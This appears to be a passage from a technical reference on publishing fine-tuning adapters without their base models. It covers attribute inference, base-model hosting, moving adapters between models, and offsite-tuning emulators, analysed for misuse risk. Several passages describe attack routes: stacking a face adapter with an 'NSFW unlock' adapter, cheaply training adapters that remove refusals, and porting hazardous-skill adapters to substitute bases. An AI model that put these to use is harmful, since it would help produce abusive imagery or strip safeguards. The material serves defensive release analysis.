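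Salama and colleagues measured success by how often the predicted number of images was exactly right. Han and colleagues' score, given below, is the probability that their method ranks a randomly chosen adapter with a given attribute above a randomly chosen one without it.

| Study | What it predicted | Score | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salama and colleagues | Number of training images, from 1 to 6 | 69% | 17% |
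| Salama and colleagues | Number of training images, six options from 1 to 50 | 86% | 17% |
| Salama and colleagues | Number of training images, five options from 1 to 1,000 | 92% | 20% |
| Han and colleagues | Facial features in the training photographs | 90% | 50% |
| Han and colleagues | Traits of the birds in the training photographs | 74% | 50% |
| Han and colleagues | Emotions in the training text | 61% | 50% |

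The result for text is much weaker than the results for images. Han and colleagues did better at predicting how well a language model with a given adapter would score on school science questions, with an average error of about a third of a percentage point. Putterman, Lim and colleagues had earlier trained thousands of adapters and predicted from them, among other things, whether the person in the training photographs had facial hair and which sources a language model's training data came from (*Learning on LoRAs*, 2024).

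None of these methods recovers the training examples, and they all depend on having many labelled adapters for the same base. Salama and colleagues made theirs by fine-tuning the base, which an outsider cannot do if the base is secret. Han and colleagues' network does not need the base once it is trained, but training it requires labelled adapters. A developer who publishes hundreds of adapters for a secret model, each with a description, would be supplying them. *Adapters as Data* (2026) uses a collection of adapters to generate new ones, for instance with a different identity or a single edited attribute.

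Membership inference is a more precise attack on privacy, in which the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record they have was in the training data. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) combines fifteen such attacks on fine-tuned language models. Someone who has only the adapter cannot carry them out, because they require running the record through the full model, and several also compare the result with that of the original pretrained model.

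Some adapters reveal more because they contain parts of the base model. In standard LoRA, the product BA holds only what fine-tuning added. But before Apple compresses the larger model it runs on its servers, it moves the strongest directions of the original weight matrices into an adapter, according to its technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025). It then compresses only the remainder, which reduces the damage from compression. Anyone who published such an adapter would also be publishing the most important part of the matrices it covers.

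### Someone has to host the base

Neither attackers nor honest recipients can run an adapter without the base model. A hospital that receives an adapter for reading medical notes needs someone who has the base model to agree to run it, and that usually means sending the notes to that host.

The host of the base model decides which adapters to load, what to log and when to replace the base with a newer version. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) object in *OML* that the owner of a closed model can filter inputs, modify outputs or change the model without the user's consent, and that users "cannot verify model behavior". A user with a copy of the adapter can check that the file has not changed, but not that the host is applying it to the same base as before, or applying it at all.

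Apple's adapter toolkit shows how much depends on the company that controls the base model. In 2025 Apple let outside app developers use the language model of about 3 billion parameters on its phones and computers. They could train a rank-32 LoRA adapter to teach the model a new skill. Apple suggested 100 to 1,000 training examples for a basic task and at least 5,000 for a complex one.

According to Apple's download page, *Foundation Models adapter training*, any member of its developer programme who accepted the terms could get a toolkit that included a copy of the base model for training and testing. Apple still controlled deployment, because developers needed its permission, called an entitlement, to include an adapter in a published app, and the adapter ran on a model that Apple installed and updated.

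Each adapter worked with only one version of that model. The toolkit wrote the base model's signature into the adapter file, and the operating system compared it with the signature of the installed model. In August 2025, developers reported that adapters they had just trained would not load on a new test version of macOS, because Apple had changed the model but had not yet updated the toolkit. The signature check detects only a difference between versions, so the adapters might still have worked reasonably well on the new model, but the developers could not test this.

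Each adapter took up about 160 megabytes, about a fifth of the size of its base model, which Apple had compressed to 2 bits per weight, or roughly 750 megabytes. Developers therefore stored a separate adapter for every model version on a server, and each phone downloaded the one it needed. *Foundation Models Custom Adapters* (Crosley, May 2026) described this as a commitment to retrain on Apple's schedule and quoted Apple's assurance that "a new toolkit will be released for every system model update".

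Apple has since abandoned the scheme. Version 26.0.0 of the toolkit is the last and does not work with version 27 of Apple's operating systems. A developer who asked about an update in the Apple forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* was told "we're no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27". Developers still have their adapter files, but customers who install the new system no longer have a model that works with them.

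Apple disabled a whole class of modified models on updated devices without recalling any files, and that ability makes the arrangement attractive for safety. But the developers, whose adapters were presumably harmless, lost work because of a decision they had no part in.

### Harmful adapters for public base models

Most adapters on sharing sites are for public base models, so nobody can control them by withholding the base. Image generators are the main example. *LoRAShield* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how users share adapters on Civitai, LiblibAI and Hugging Face. A complete image model often takes up more than 5 gigabytes and an adapter about 100 megabytes, so users upload adapters and state which base each one fits. Many are portrait adapters. A person trains one on photographs of themselves, and others can then use it to generate new pictures of that person.

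Chen and colleagues are mainly concerned with people who misuse a harmless adapter. Someone can download a portrait adapter and generate pornographic or defamatory pictures of its owner. When they tested Civitai's own image service, they produced harmful pictures from shared adapters even though the site claims to prevent this. Users who run the model at home can turn off its safety filter.

An attacker can also use several adapters at once, because their corrections add up:

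W' = W + α₁B₁A₁ + α₂B₂A₂

Someone could combine an adapter that reproduces a person's face with one of the "NSFW unlock" adapters that make a model produce explicit images. Neither adapter has to contain the harmful combination, so a site that reviews each upload separately could approve the face adapter, and it could still be misused.

Chen and colleagues propose LoRAShield, a defence that edits an adapter before the site publishes it. The owner names the concepts to block, such as nudity. The site then adjusts the adapter's weights in the layers where the text prompt steers the image, until prompts about a blocked concept have nearly the same effect as safe ones. It repeats this for varied wordings and for prompts designed to defeat the edit. The site doesn't need the adapter's training photographs, which owners may want to keep private. An edit takes about 14 seconds and 0.23 gigabytes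 of memory. The methods Chen and colleagues compare it with edit the whole image model and take between 6 minutes and 8 hours.

Chen and colleagues report that the edited adapters resisted misuse and still worked for their intended purpose. They considered attackers who try clever prompts or add a second adapter. They left out attackers who move the adapter to a different base model or fine-tune it again on harmful images, because they reasoned that either would spoil the image quality.

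That may be too optimistic about the choice of base. Popular models such as DreamShaper and Realistic Vision are extended versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, so an attacker can try an adapter on a close relative of its original base. The defence also fails if the unedited adapter is available elsewhere, or if the attacker has enough photographs of the victim to train a new one.

LoRAShield helps only when owners want their adapters protected. The maker of an "unlock" adapter wants the harmful result and will not ask the site to remove the adapter, so the site has to find such adapters itself. Putterman and colleagues suggest detecting harmful fine-tunes from their weights, which would be quicker than running every upload. Han and colleagues' score of 61 percent on emotions in text suggests that this would be difficult for language models, although removing refusals may leave a clearer trace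 than a difference in emotion. If the base model is public, the site can also run the adapter and test it directly, though this takes longer.

Even a perfect filter would cover only the sites that use it. When the base model is public, the only reliable way to keep others from getting a harmful adapter is not to publish it. Lermen and colleagues did not release their Llama 2 adapter for this reason, although others could cheaply train a similar one.

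### Is an adapter worth publishing alone?

Suppose the base is secure and several companies are licensed to host it. A customer with the adapter file can switch hosts without repeating the fine-tuning. Researchers can examine how training changed the model, using methods like those of Han and colleagues. The developer can withdraw the capability by no longer serving the base.

These benefits are modest. Outsiders can test the fine-tuned model for dangerous abilities or hidden flaws only if the host lets them, and even then they have to trust that they are testing the same model everyone else uses. The statistical methods can suggest what an adapter was trained on, but they cannot replace asking the model questions and reading its answers. The European index lists Alpaca's weights as published "through a diff", which was meaningful openness only because people could obtain LLaMA.

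Publishing an adapter without its base model gives honest users little more than offering the same fine-tuned model through an API, since they need someone else to host the model either way. But if the base model ever leaks, everyone who saved the adapter will have the fine-tuned model.

If the base model leaks, how much a published adapter adds to the damage depends on the adapter. One that only removes refusals adds little, because anyone with the base can train a replacement cheaply. One trained on scarce and hazardous material adds more, because a thief who had only the base would still have to find that material. A developer should not publish such an adapter on the assumption that its base will stay secret.

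## Running an adapter on an approximate base model

An attacker can try a published adapter on a downloadable model that resembles its base, without waiting for the base itself to leak. How well this works depends on the substitute. Judging how much it matters requires comparing the result with what the attacker could have done without the adapter.

### From a compressed copy to a different family

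From nearest to furthest, the possible substitutes are roughly these:

| Approximate base | How it differs from the original | Does the adapter load? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy | The same weights, stored with fewer bits each | Yes |
| Earlier or later version | The developer trained it for less or more time | Yes, if the architecture is unchanged |
| Fine-tuned descendant | Someone trained it further for a purpose of their own | Yes |
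| Pruned or distilled model | It lacks some parts, and the rest learned to imitate the original | In the parts that remain |
| Independently trained model of the same design | Training started from different random numbers | Yes |
| Model from a different family | Other widths, layers and vocabulary | No, unless someone converts it |

The order is not strict, because long additional training can change a model more than light pruning does. Developers sometimes deliberately supply a weakened copy of the base model as a substitute, so that outsiders can train adapters on it.

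An adapter trained for one model can load on another without working there. Two models trained independently to the same design have matrices of identical sizes, so loading produces no error. But training does not fix what each position in a layer's output represents. Someone could shuffle the positions in one layer, adjust the next layer to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. Two training runs that start from different random numbers will almost certainly end up with different arrangements.

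### Why distance matters

Suppose a layer of the original model receives the input x. The adapter adds BAx to the layer's output (leaving out the constant α/r, which makes no difference here). In the approximate model the earlier layers behave slightly differently, so the same layer receives x + e, and the adapter adds

BA(x + e) = BAx + BAe

BAx is the correction that the adapter learned to make, and BAe is an error. The correction carries over to the approximate model if Ae is small compared with Ax and the later layers process the result as the original model's would.

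The difference e itself need not be small, because multiplying by A removes any part of e outside the few directions that the adapter responds to. Suppose, for example, that a rank-one adapter has two inputs and A = (0.6, 0.8).

| Input the layer receives | Value | A times the input |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | (1, 2) | 2.2 |
| Near copy | (1.1, 1.9) | 2.18 |
| Large change that A ignores | (1.8, 1.4) | 2.2 |
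| Rotated representation | (2, −1) | 0.4 |

The last input is the first one rotated by 90 degrees. It has the same length and carries the same information, and a model whose other layers were built for the rotated form would work well. But the adapter makes less than a fifth of its intended correction.

Turning A by the same quarter circle gives (0.8, −0.6), and (0.8 × 2) + (−0.6 × −1) is 2.2 again. Someone who knew how the two models' coordinates relate could therefore repair the adapter, if they also adjusted B to the new model's output. Most published methods for moving adapters are designed to find this relation, and they usually require the original base model.

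### Two measures of a successful move

Researchers who move adapters between models mostly want to save companies the cost of retraining, so they ask whether the moved adapter is good enough to use. Judging misuse calls for different measures. The two below are this reference's own and do not come from the studies. They use five scores on the same test:

- s₀ is the original base without the adapter, and s₁ is the original base with it;
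- t₀ is the approximate base without the adapter, and t₁ is the approximate base with the moved adapter;
- t* is the best score a person could reach on the approximate base without the adapter, usually by fine-tuning it directly.

The surviving share is the part of the adapter's original gain that remains after the move:

surviving share = (t₁ − t₀) / (s₁ − s₀)

The advantage is what the adapter adds to what the person could have done anyway:

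advantage = t₁ − t*

Only the advantage shows whether publishing the adapter added any risk. An adapter that removes refusals might keep its full effect on a new model and still have an advantage near zero, because anyone can train a replacement, as Lermen and colleagues did for less than $200.

Few studies report s₀. When it is missing, a reasonable substitute is (t₁ − t₀) / (t* − t₀), where t* comes from retraining on the adapter's own data. This ratio is the moved adapter's gain as a share of the gain from retraining.

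### Copying an adapter to a new version

When Apple updated its on-device model, app developers could not find out whether their old adapters would have worked on it. In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026; not the group behind LoRAShield) tested a similar case with Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. For each of 19 people, they trained a personal adapter to predict which of 15 tags that person would give a film. Each started from a general adapter trained on films tagged by other people. With the personal adapters, the old model was right 58.9 percent of the time.

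The researchers then copied the adapters unchanged to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version with the same architecture and vocabulary but different weights.

| Adapter on the new version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| General adapter, with no personal data | 44.5% |
| Old personal adapter, copied | 51.6% |
| Personal adapter, retrained on that person's tags | 58.3% |

Copying gained 7.1 points over the general adapter, about half the 13.8 points that retraining gained. Copying is therefore 6.7 points worse than retraining for someone who has the person's tags and could retrain, but 7.1 points better than the general adapter, which is all that someone without the tags would otherwise have.

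The copied adapter was also less reliable than the average suggests. It gave wrong answers on 23 percent of the films that the old model had tagged correctly, compared with 17 percent for a retrained adapter. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to changes in the weights and in how the model encodes word positions, which altered the inputs the adapter had learned to use.

Whether a model has changed in the directions the adapter uses therefore matters more than how far it has changed. *ReLoRA* (2026) supports this. It attached adapters trained on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B directly to versions of the model that had undergone further pretraining on different data. How well the adapters worked depended on the kind of further pretraining.

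The *Heirloom* phone tests also provide some incidental evidence about quantised copies. The researchers trained the personal adapters on ordinary GPUs with 16-bit base weights, then ran 24 of the adapted models on phones, where the software stored most base weights in 8 bits. The phones' probabilities for the tags had a mean KL divergence (a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ) of at most 0.0022 from the GPU versions. By a standard inequality, the probability of any tag therefore moved by no more than about 3 percentage points on average. An 8-bit copy is evidently close enough for this task, but the result may not extend to 2-bit or 4-bit copies, which have larger rounding errors.

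Copying an adapter works much less well between model generations. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini has the same number of layers and the same width as Phi-3.5-mini, but its vocabulary is six times larger and its attention is organised differently, so only some of an old adapter's matrices fit. Chen and colleagues copied the matrices that fit. This changed 107 of 2,555 predictions and raised accuracy by 0.3 points over the new model's 26.3 percent without an adapter. Retraining reached 57.2 percent, so the partial copy achieved about 1 percent of the gain from retraining.

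They also tried LoRASuite, a published method that converts an adapter by matching the layers of the two models. Accuracy fell to 8.9 percent, well below the model's accuracy with no adapter. This result may understate LoRASuite's performance, because its released code did not support the two Phi models, so the researchers had to write their own version from the equations. But even after fine-tuning on up to 100 labelled films, the converted adapter did worse than a new adapter given the same training.

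### Fitting the adapter to the new weights

LoRASuite is one of the methods that compare the two models' weights and recalculate the adapter with little or no training. Some researchers do the same with task vectors, which are full-size weight differences. Chen and colleagues list TransFusion among the methods that first align the two models' layers, attention heads or main directions.

Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LORA-X*, prepare the adapter for the move before anyone trains it. Their method, LoRA-X, has three steps:

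1. Split each of the base model's weight matrices with a singular value decomposition, W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold the directions and Σ the strengths.
2. Freeze the directions and train only small changes to the strongest strengths, usually 320 numbers per matrix. The adapter can then amplify or weaken features the model already has, but it cannot add new ones.
3. Project the resulting update onto the directions of the corresponding matrix in the new model. Where the two matrices have too little in common, use a better-matching layer or leave that layer out.

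The projection in the third step is

ΔW′ = UₜUₜᵀ ΔW VₜVₜᵀ

where ΔW is the original update and Uₜ and Vₜ hold the new model's directions. Their published code keeps all of these directions. For a square matrix of full rank, the directions span the whole space, and the formula returns ΔW unchanged. In such layers LoRA-X amounts to copying the update directly, so its success must come mainly from how the adapter was built and which layers the researchers chose.

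The researchers mostly tested artistic styles on image generators. They moved adapters from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor SDXL to models closely related to each, and compared them with adapters trained directly on those models. The scores below are for a style called BlueFire. They come from HPSv2, which automatically rates image quality and how well the image matches the prompt.

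| New model | Relation to the original | Trained there | Moved there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic Vision 3.0 | Fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.331 | 0.332 |
| SD Efficient 1.0 | Pruned and distilled from Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.296 | 0.307 |
| Realistic Vision XL 3.0 | Fine-tuned from SDXL | 0.319 | 0.319 |
| SSD-1B | Distilled from SDXL | 0.316 | 0.300 |

The advantage is close to zero in all four cases, between −0.016 and +0.011. The surviving share cannot be calculated because Farhadzadeh and colleagues do not report how the new models score without an adapter. A good image generator can produce attractive pictures that match the prompt without using the requested style, so part of each score probably comes from the base model.

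Ordinary LoRA adapters, which make up most of those on sharing sites, transferred less well than LoRA-X. A rank-32 adapter scored 0.315 when trained on SD Efficient and 0.247 when trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then moved to SD Efficient. At rank 16 the drop was smaller, from 0.265 to 0.241. A developer who wants an adapter to be useless on other base models therefore has a reason to avoid LoRA-X, but even an ordinary adapter may keep some of its effect on a closely related model.

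The researchers also used the overlap between the directions in two models to calculate how hard moving an adapter between them should be, with difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1. The predicted difficulty was below 0.5 within each Stable Diffusion family and higher between the two families. In their one test on a language model, they moved an adapter from a saved version of TinyLlama trained on about 3 trillion tokens to an earlier one trained on 2.5 trillion. The moved adapter slightly outscored one trained on the earlier version.

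### Moving adapters between model families

*Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to ordinary adapters and to language models of different families and sizes. It splits the corresponding weight matrices of both models into directions and strengths and keeps only the strongest directions, 320 in the experiments. It then finds the linear transformation that best turns the original model's directions into the new model's, and uses it to rebuild the update. The idea can be written as

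ΔW′ = Uₜ(UₛᵀΔWVₛ)Vₜᵀ

where Uₛ and Vₛ hold the original model's directions. The expression in brackets describes the update in terms of the original's directions, and the outer matrices replace these with the new model's. (The formula printed in the paper works only when both models' matrices have the same size.) The conversion took about six minutes on one data-centre GPU and needed no training data.

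This procedure pairs the strongest direction in one model with the strongest in the other, the second strongest with the second strongest, and so on. The paired directions are not guaranteed to represent the same thing. Xia and colleagues point out that 320 directions hold over 99 percent of a base matrix's energy (the sum of its directions' squared strengths), but an adapter's update may lie largely in the directions the method discards. *DART* (2026), a study of reusing adapters on faster, distilled video generators, warns that preserving an adapter's rank or energy does not establish that its effect survives.

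The researchers moved adapters between Meta's LLaMA, Google's Gemma and two sizes of Qwen, and tested the adapted models on science and common-sense questions. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for two of the four models. If direct training made a model worse, the moved adapter's advantage is measured against the untouched model, because a person could leave the model alone.

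| New model and test | Gain from the moved adapter | Gain from direct training | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, ARC-Challenge | +2.27 | +2.44 | −0.17 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, ARC-Easy | +0.71 | −0.31 | +0.71 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, OpenBookQA | 0.00 | −0.60 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, HellaSwag | +0.10 | +4.35 | −4.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ARC-Challenge | +3.76 | +2.11 | +1.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ARC-Easy | +0.20 | +0.76 | −0.56 |
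| Gemma-2-2B, OpenBookQA | 0.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Gemma-2-2B, HellaSwag | 0.00 | −1.54 | 0.00 |

Across the four models and four tests, the moved adapters had a positive advantage in three of sixteen cases, one of them by only 0.02 points. In seven cases they changed the score by 0.02 points or less, as expected if the conversion had discarded most of the update. The two ARC-Challenge results in the table account for nearly four fifths of the total gain, but that test has only about a thousand questions, so chance can shift a score by a point or more.

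Xia and colleagues report average relative gains of 0.85 percent for moved adapters and 0.98 percent for directly trained ones, which makes them look almost equally good. But the simple averages of the sixteen results in their table are 0.67 percent for moved adapters and 1.32 percent for directly trained ones.

There is also reason to doubt that the gains came from the adapters. The adapters moved to LLaMA for the two ARC tests came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the ARC-Easy adapter had improved the score by 0.02 points. On LLaMA it apparently added 0.71 points, a surviving share of about 3,500 percent, which makes no sense if the adapter was transferring skill. Resizing the adapter's matrices to fit LLaMA, without any alignment, added 0.60 points on the same test. On ARC-Challenge the resized adapter lowered the score by 0.18 points, so alignment may have helped there.

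### Teaching the new model from the old one

Another way to move an adapter's effect is to run the original base with its adapter and train a new adapter to imitate the answers. The two models then do not need matching weights or even the same vocabulary. Wang, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Trans-LoRA*, designed such a method for companies that host customers' adapters but may not keep the customers' data. It works as follows:

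1. While the original training data is still available, the host trains a second adapter that turns a language model into a discriminator, which tells real training questions from artificial ones.
2. When a new base model arrives, the host shows it five real examples and asks it to write more questions of the same kind.
3. The discriminator discards the questions that it can recognise as artificial.
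4. The original model, with its adapter attached, answers the rest.
5. The host trains a new adapter on these answers for the new base.

Each transfer took about ten hours on one GPU. When moving adapters from Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 13B, the full procedure raised the average score on 27 reasoning tasks from 37.85 to 43.41 percent. The score was 41.95 percent without the discriminator. It was 37.32 percent when random Wikipedia text replaced the questions, slightly below the untouched model's score.

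Wang and colleagues call the transfer lossless because the new model with the transferred adapter usually beats both the old model with its adapter and the new model without one. Their transfer from Llama 2 7B to the stronger Gemma 7B shows that the term can be misleading. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Llama 2 7B with its adapter | Gemma 7B alone | Gemma 7B after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
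| Reasoning (BBH) | 43.3 | 37.8 | 44.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 45.9 | 60.5 | 61.2 |
| Python programming (MBPP) | 27.2 | 37.9 | 48.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.6 | 40.6 | 41.6 |

Almost all of the final score on general knowledge comes from Gemma itself. Wang and colleagues suspect that pretraining matters more than fine-tuning on this test. On programming, the teacher solved 27.2 percent of the problems, fewer than the student solved before learning from it, but the student still improved by almost 11 points. The student is very unlikely to have learned that much programming from a weaker model. The Gemma models in the study had not been instruction-tuned, so they may mainly have learned how to format an answer. There are no results for adapters trained directly on Gemma with the original data, so the advantage of training them that way is unknown.

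*Heirloom* includes a better test of where the gains come from. Chen and colleagues used the old personal models as teachers for Qwen3.5-4B, a newer-generation model with different layers and a larger vocabulary. With only a general adapter, the new model tagged 46.7 percent of films correctly. After learning from the old personal model's predictions on the person's stored film descriptions, without their tags, it reached 59.5 percent. With a teacher that lacked the personal adapter, it reached only 43.9 percent, so the improvement here clearly came from what the adapter had learned.

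The phone did not need to keep the film descriptions. When the new model wrote its own, accuracy still reached 56.7 percent, achieving 69 percent of the gain from retraining. If a withheld base model and its adapter leak, someone who obtains them can probably transfer at least part of the fine-tuned skill to a newer, better model without seeing the training data.

*TiTok* (2025) is a more selective version of this approach. It compares the original model's predictions with and without the adapter, token by token, and trains the new model mainly on the tokens where the adapter makes the most difference.

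### Using a moved adapter as a head start

An attacker with some training data could also start fine-tuning from a moved adapter. *GRAFT* (Dinh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by moving adapters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a related model that can also process images.

They first ran 461 short texts through both models and recorded what each layer received as input. For each type of input, they then calculated the matrix T that best converts the new model's values into the original's:

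XₜT ≈ Xₛ

Matching rows of Xₜ and Xₛ hold the values for the same token in the new and original models, respectively. In the rank-one example, T would be the quarter turn that takes (2, −1) back to (1, 2). Replacing A with ATᵀ builds this conversion into the adapter. Unlike Cross-LoRA, GRAFT measures how the two models represent the same text, so it needn't assume that their strongest directions correspond.

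The researchers then fine-tuned the converted adapters on ten text tasks and compared them with new adapters that started from random numbers, using the same data and number of training steps for both. Average accuracy was 83.3 percent with the converted adapters and 82.2 percent with the new ones, a difference of 1.17 points before rounding. This is the most direct published estimate of the advantage of starting from a converted adapter, since both sets of adapters were fine-tuned on the new model.

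The estimate is uncertain, however. The moved adapters had ranks from 8 to 128, while the new ones all had rank 16, so some of the gain may come from the moved adapters' size. The researchers did not test the moved adapters without T or report their scores before training. Results also varied widely between runs. On one task, rating Amazon reviews, the head start changed the score by +5, −3 and +1 points in three runs that differed only in when unrelated image tasks took place.

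Chen and colleagues found the opposite effect. On the updated Qwen3-4B, retraining from the copied personal adapter gave results 1 point worse than retraining from the new model's general adapter. With the partly copied Phi adapters, the results were 4.5 points worse. The general adapter was a much stronger starting point than random numbers because it had already been trained on the task. A moved adapter may therefore be a useful head start only for someone who has nothing better suited to the new model.

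### What works without the original base

These methods assume that the person moving the adapter owns it and still has the old base model, which an attacker facing an adapter-only release lacks.

| Method | What it needs besides the adapter and the new model |
|---|---|
| Direct copying | Nothing |
| LoRA-X | An adapter trained in a special way, and the original weights to choose the layers |
| Cross-LoRA | The original weights |
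| Trans-LoRA, TiTok, Heirloom | The original model, running with its adapter |
| GRAFT | The original model to calculate T, and training data for the new task |

Without the base model, the attacker is mostly limited to copying the adapter directly. They could also apply LoRA-X's projection formula, which uses only the adapter and the new model's weights, without choosing the layers. If the developer offers the fine-tuned model through an API, the attacker could train another model to imitate its answers, but this would not require the adapter file.

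Directly copying an adapter worked partially on an updated version of the same model and hardly at all on the next generation. Resized Qwen adapters had small and inconsistent effects on LLaMA in the one test that came close to copying between families. The studies did not cover copying between independently trained models of the same design. The rotation example suggests that this would fail, because the two models' coordinates would be unrelated.

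An adapter-only release therefore protects least against misuse when a model similar to the withheld base is public. If a company built its private base by further training an open model, or has published an earlier version of the base, anyone can use that public model as an approximate copy. If the company trained the base from scratch and released nothing similar, an attacker has only distant substitutes.

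### Would a harmful adapter survive the move?

These studies moved adapters for harmless tasks such as film tagging, image styles and school questions. None moved an adapter that removes refusals or teaches a hazardous skill, so any conclusion about harmful adapters is an inference.

Whether an adapter works on an approximate base model hardly affects the risk from refusal removal. A replacement adapter is so cheap to train that reusing an existing one, even if it worked perfectly, would save an attacker only a little trouble.

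Hazardous skills are different because good training data for them may be scarce and expensive. The benign studies compare moved adapters with retraining on the full original data, which an attacker without that data could not do. It is therefore not reassuring when moved adapters do worse than retraining in these studies. On the updated Qwen3-4B, copied adapters scored 6.7 points below retraining but 7.1 points above the model with no personalization, and the second comparison is the relevant one for an attacker without data.

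Keeping half of an adapter's benefit on film tagging does not mean that half of a hazardous skill would survive. Film tagging requires one short answer chosen from 15 tags, and a model that is slightly off can still choose correctly. Planning laboratory work takes many steps, and an error in one can spoil the rest, so a small loss in accuracy might make the result useless. But an expert who can spot the errors might find a damaged adapter good enough. As open models improve, the substitute base models will also know more without an adapter, so the adapter may add less.

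The developer is in the best position to test how well an adapter works on an approximate base model, because it has both the original base model and the training data. Before publishing an adapter alone, it could apply the adapter to the closest public models and measure what it adds. It should compare the result with what an outsider could achieve by training those models on public data. Comparing it with the developer's own retraining on the original data would understate the adapter's usefulness to an attacker. The developer should also repeat the test whenever a model more similar to the base becomes public, although it can't recall an adapter it has already published.

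## Sharing a weakened copy of the base for training

A developer can also have customers train on an approximate copy of the base and then move the result to the real model.

Suppose a hospital wants to fine-tune a company's private model on patient records. The hospital is not allowed to send out the records, and the company will not hand over its weights. *Offsite-Tuning* (Xiao, Lin and Han, 2023) proposed that the company give the hospital a weakened copy of part of the model, called an emulator, to train against.

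### How offsite-tuning works

In offsite-tuning, "adapter" means several whole layers at the two ends of the model, which are much larger than a pair of LoRA matrices. "Outer layers" is a clearer name. For OPT-1.3B, a 24-layer language model from Meta, the procedure is as follows:

1. The owner splits the model into trainable outer layers (the first two and the last two) and a frozen middle of 20 layers.
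2. The owner drops 12 of the middle layers at roughly even intervals. If the middle layers are numbered 1 to 20, then 1, 3, 6, 9, 11, 14, 17 and 20 remain.
3. The owner distils the full middle into these eight layers. Both versions receive the same input x, and training reduces the average of ‖E*(x) − E(x)‖², the squared distance between the short middle's output E*(x) and the full middle's output E(x). The result is the emulator.
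4. The owner sends the user the outer layers and the emulator. The user trains the outer layers on private data and leaves the emulator frozen.
5. The user returns the outer layers, and the owner attaches them to the original 20-layer middle. This is the plug-in model.

To adjust the first two layers, the training algorithm has to trace errors in the answer back through the middle of the model. It can use a rough copy of the middle and still get approximately the right adjustments.

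The user also needs less hardware. With LoRA matrices inside the outer layers, Xiao and colleagues trained 590,000 numbers instead of 201 million, with almost the same result. This took 6.2 gigabytes of memory, compared with 30.5 for full fine-tuning. To use the plug-in model after training, though, the hospital still has to send new records to the company.

*On the Evolution of Federated Post-Training Large Language Models* (2025) describes how other researchers have extended the method to many data owners training together. *PEMA* (2023) proposes a small LoRA-like module instead, partly to avoid the computation that distillation requires.

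### How much worse is the emulator?

Xiao and colleagues set three conditions for success. The plug-in model must outperform the untuned full model, or the training was pointless. It must come close to full fine-tuning, or the user gives up too much quality for privacy. It must also clearly outperform the tuned emulator, which is the short model with its trained outer layers. The third condition protects the owner's model, because a user who is happy with the tuned emulator can keep it and doesn't need the full model.

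The table gives their results for OPT-1.3B, as percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Full model, untuned | Full fine-tuning | Tuned emulator | Plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions | 4.6 | 31.2 | 24.3 | 26.2 |
| SciQ | 84.4 | 92.5 | 92.2 | 92.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 23.4 | 31.4 | 24.8 | 29.0 |
| PIQA | 71.6 | 75.2 | 71.6 | 74.5 |
| HellaSwag | 41.5 | 42.7 | 37.0 | 43.3 |
| Average of all eight tests | 42.5 | 49.9 | 46.6 | 49.0 |

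WebQuestions asks for short facts, such as the name of the Dominican Republic's currency. Full fine-tuning adds 26.6 points to the untuned model's score. The shares of that gain are

tuned emulator: (24.3 − 4.6) / (31.2 − 4.6) = 74 percent

plug-in: (26.2 − 4.6) / (31.2 − 4.6) = 81 percent

A user who returns the outer layers to the owner therefore gains 1.9 points, or about 39 more correct answers out of roughly 2,000, which is a weak incentive to return them.

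On HellaSwag, the common-sense test, the tuned emulator scores lower than even the untuned full model. Fine-tuning the full model adds only 1.2 points, so the test mostly measures what the model learned in pretraining. Dropping 12 layers removed some of that knowledge, and neither distillation nor fine-tuning restored it.

A narrow trained skill may therefore survive in a weakened copy while general ability does not, but the skill doesn't always survive. On OpenBookQA the tuned emulator got less than a fifth of the fine-tuning gain, and on PIQA it got none.

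The skill that survived on WebQuestions may also be shallow. Meta's LLaMA-13B scores 0.0 percent on this test before fine-tuning. A model of that size surely knows some of the answers, such as the names of currencies, so it probably failed to answer in the form the test expects. If fine-tuning mostly taught the models that form, it was closer to removing refusals than to teaching a new subject.

Because the user trained these outer layers on the emulator, the table also does not measure how well a skill trained on the full base would work when moved to the emulator. That case matters for adapter-only release. The models are also small and old. OPT dates from 2022, and GPT-2 XL, the other language model that Xiao and colleagues distilled, dates from 2019.

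### When the emulator does as well as the real model

For GPT-2 XL, the plug-in scored 19.9 percent on WebQuestions and the tuned emulator scored 18.9 percent. For two image models tested on six sets of pictures, the plug-in's lead was always less than a point. Xiao and colleagues suggest that small and large image models may do about equally well on these tests. If a small model can already do a task, the owner protects little by withholding the large one.

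The condition can also fail outright. In *CRaSh*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2023) made emulators of OPT-1.3B without distillation. With the original choice of layers, the tuned emulator scored 21.8 percent on WebQuestions and the plug-in scored 21.4. When they spread the trainable layers through the model and dropped layers that closely resembled their neighbours, the emulator scored 24.3 and the plug-in only 17.7. On this test, a user who returned the trained layers would have got a worse model back. The layers had probably adapted to the emulator's shortened middle and fitted the full model's middle less well.

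Zhang and colleagues improved the result by repeating the remaining layers in place of the dropped ones, so that the emulator was as deep as the original during training. The plug-in then led 23.7 to 21.8.

The gap also depends on how the owner builds the emulator. Xiao and colleagues reported a reassuringly large gap for OPT-6.7B on WebQuestions, where the tuned emulator scored 8.0 percent and the plug-in 23.9 percent. Zhang and colleagues used the same number of layers, but their emulator scored 22.1 percent and their plug-in 26.1 percent. Users could try repeating layers themselves, since they already have them. An owner who measures the gap without testing this may overestimate it.

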